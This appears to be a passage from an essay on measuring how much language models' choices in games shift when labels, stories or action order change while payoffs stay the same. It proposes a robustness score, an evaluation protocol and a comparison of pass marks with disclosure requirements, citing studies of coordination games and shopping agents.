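Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, propose a single score for how far a model's choices change when the description of a game changes but the payoffs do not. Their definition covers new stories and new labels alike. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each action under two descriptions, and M is the average of P and Q, the difference between them is

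D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)].

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. The robustness score is

R = 1 − max D(P, Q),

where the maximum is over all pairs of descriptions, so the two most different descriptions determine the score.

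As an example, suppose that a model chooses an action 90 per cent of the time under one label and 50 per cent under another. The average M gives that action a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3. The first sum is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168,

and the second is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126.

Half of each adds up to 0.147, so R is about 0.85. Two copies of this model would match 82 per cent of the time in the button game with the first label but 50 per cent with the second, even though that R sounds fairly robust. The next table gives the scores for other changes.

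| Probability under one label | Probability under another | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read cooperation rates off the charts in Lorè and Heydari's 2024 study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, and did not run any models themselves. They compared two of the study's stories, a business meeting and a conversation between friends, in four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business story but cooperated 98.7 per cent of the time in the friendly one, which gives a score of about 0.05.

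Because the rates were approximate, the analysis was also run with every effect shrunk by 30 per cent, which raises the average score from about 0.69 to 0.78. The analysis includes no label swaps, although the paper lists them as a future test. It therefore shows that stories had a large influence on three old models but provides no evidence about letters.

The score also depends on how often the experimenter runs each version. Suppose a model always chooses by tossing a fair coin and answers each of 12 versions ten times. By chance, it would typically choose a given action about 75 per cent of the time in one version and 25 per cent in another, for a score of about 0.8. With 40 answers per version, the score would be about 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore usually fail this model in the smaller test, even though it is perfectly invariant, so any threshold should be set according to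 the sample size and the number of versions.

### A protocol for two-player games

An evaluation that separates these effects could have five parts.

1. **Shared relabelling.** Use at least three letter pairs, swap the letters within each pair, and give both players the same labels. In repeated games, change the letters in the players' memories too, because the bias towards M in the naming game appeared only once agents had a history.
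2. **Independent relabelling.** Draw the labels and the order separately for each player, and compare how often the players succeed with the rate under shared relabelling. Run one version in which the prompt explains that the other player may see different labels, so that a player who can adapt has a chance to do so.
3. **Order reversal.** List the actions in both orders for every assignment of letters. Reversing the order is how Sobotka and colleagues told letter bias from position bias. Where the payoffs appear as a list, reverse that list in a separate test.
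4. **Meaningful and arbitrary names.** Compare words such as "Cooperate" with neutral names. Replace the meaningful words instead of exchanging them, so that the prompt stays accurate.
5. **A change in payoffs.** Make a different action the best one while keeping the labels the same, and check whether the model's choice changes.

The results should include the probability of each action in every version, not just the average. Readers can then calculate how much more often the model chooses an action when it comes first or has a particular letter. The results should also include the matching rates under shared and independent relabelling. When the players want different outcomes, the results should include each player's payoff as well as the total.

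Much of this relabelling can be done without collecting more answers. An experimenter who would otherwise collect 480 answers to one prompt can collect 40 answers to each of 12 versions. If a model chooses each action about half the time, the margin of error is still about 4.5 percentage points for both its average choice and the share of answers that go to the first option, because every answer counts towards both. The margin for a single version is about 15 points. Foster collected only ten answers per version from the commercial models because of the cost.

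Independent relabelling may not require new runs. In a one-round game without messages, neither player's choice can influence the other's, so an experimenter can pair answers a model has already given to differently labelled versions of the game. New runs are necessary if the prompt mentions that the labels may differ, or if players see each other's earlier moves.

### A pass mark or disclosure

A requirement could oblige developers just to publish these results, or it could also set a minimum that a model must meet. Publication alone does not remove a bias, as Foster notes about audits of choice frequencies, and few users of shopping agents will read a table of position effects. A minimum gives the developer a stronger reason to fix the bias.

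A model can pass a test of label invariance by ignoring the game. A model that chooses by tossing a fair coin in every game gets a perfect robustness score if the sample is large enough, even when one action is clearly better. In the analysis by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had the highest score of the three models, 0.967 after the adjustment, mainly because it seldom cooperated under either story. In Harmony, where cooperating is always better, it cooperated in only 19 per cent of games with the business story and 43 per cent of games with the friendly one.

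Models may also repeat one action whatever the situation. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. A near-equilibrium strategy varied its action with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but the model always chose the same action in 10 of them. A model that bets on every hand will pass a relabelling test if its habit is tied to betting itself and not to the letter that labels it.

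This is why the protocol includes a change in payoffs. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest measuring the response with a number λ, where the probability of cooperating is

e^(λΔu) / (1 + e^(λΔu)),

and Δu is how much more the model can expect to earn by cooperating than by defecting. A model that tosses a coin has a λ of zero, while a model that follows the payoffs closely has a large one. They describe this as an optional extension and report no results for it. It also can't be calculated for a tied game, where Δu is zero, so the experimenter needs a second game in which one action is better.

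Kingston and colleagues withhold the score for a model's beliefs, and give the reason, when neither its actions nor its stated beliefs respond to what it sees. An evaluator could do the same for label invariance and give no score to a model that does not respond to payoffs.

A pass mark would do the most harm in tied coordination games, where relying on a shared label is the right thing to do. Models could pass easily enough by using a tool that supplies random numbers. When Foster asked models to choose between two letters with given probabilities, such a tool cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But copies that used the tool to pass would match no more often than chance in the button game.

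The case for a pass mark is much stronger when an agent has no partner to match, as in the shop. Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much more an agent would pay for an otherwise identical product because it came first. The premium was at most 3.2 per cent for price-sensitive models, but 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and over 80 per cent for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. A limit on this premium would protect customers directly and would be easier to interpret than a robustness score. The test would still need the price comparison, because a shopper that chose at random would have no position bias but would often buy the more expensive product.

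For agents that have to coordinate, requiring disclosure is better than setting a single pass mark, because users whose agents share a list need the result for shared relabelling, while users whose agents build their own lists need the result for independent relabelling. The published results also need to identify the exact model version, since an update can change a model's position bias, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash.
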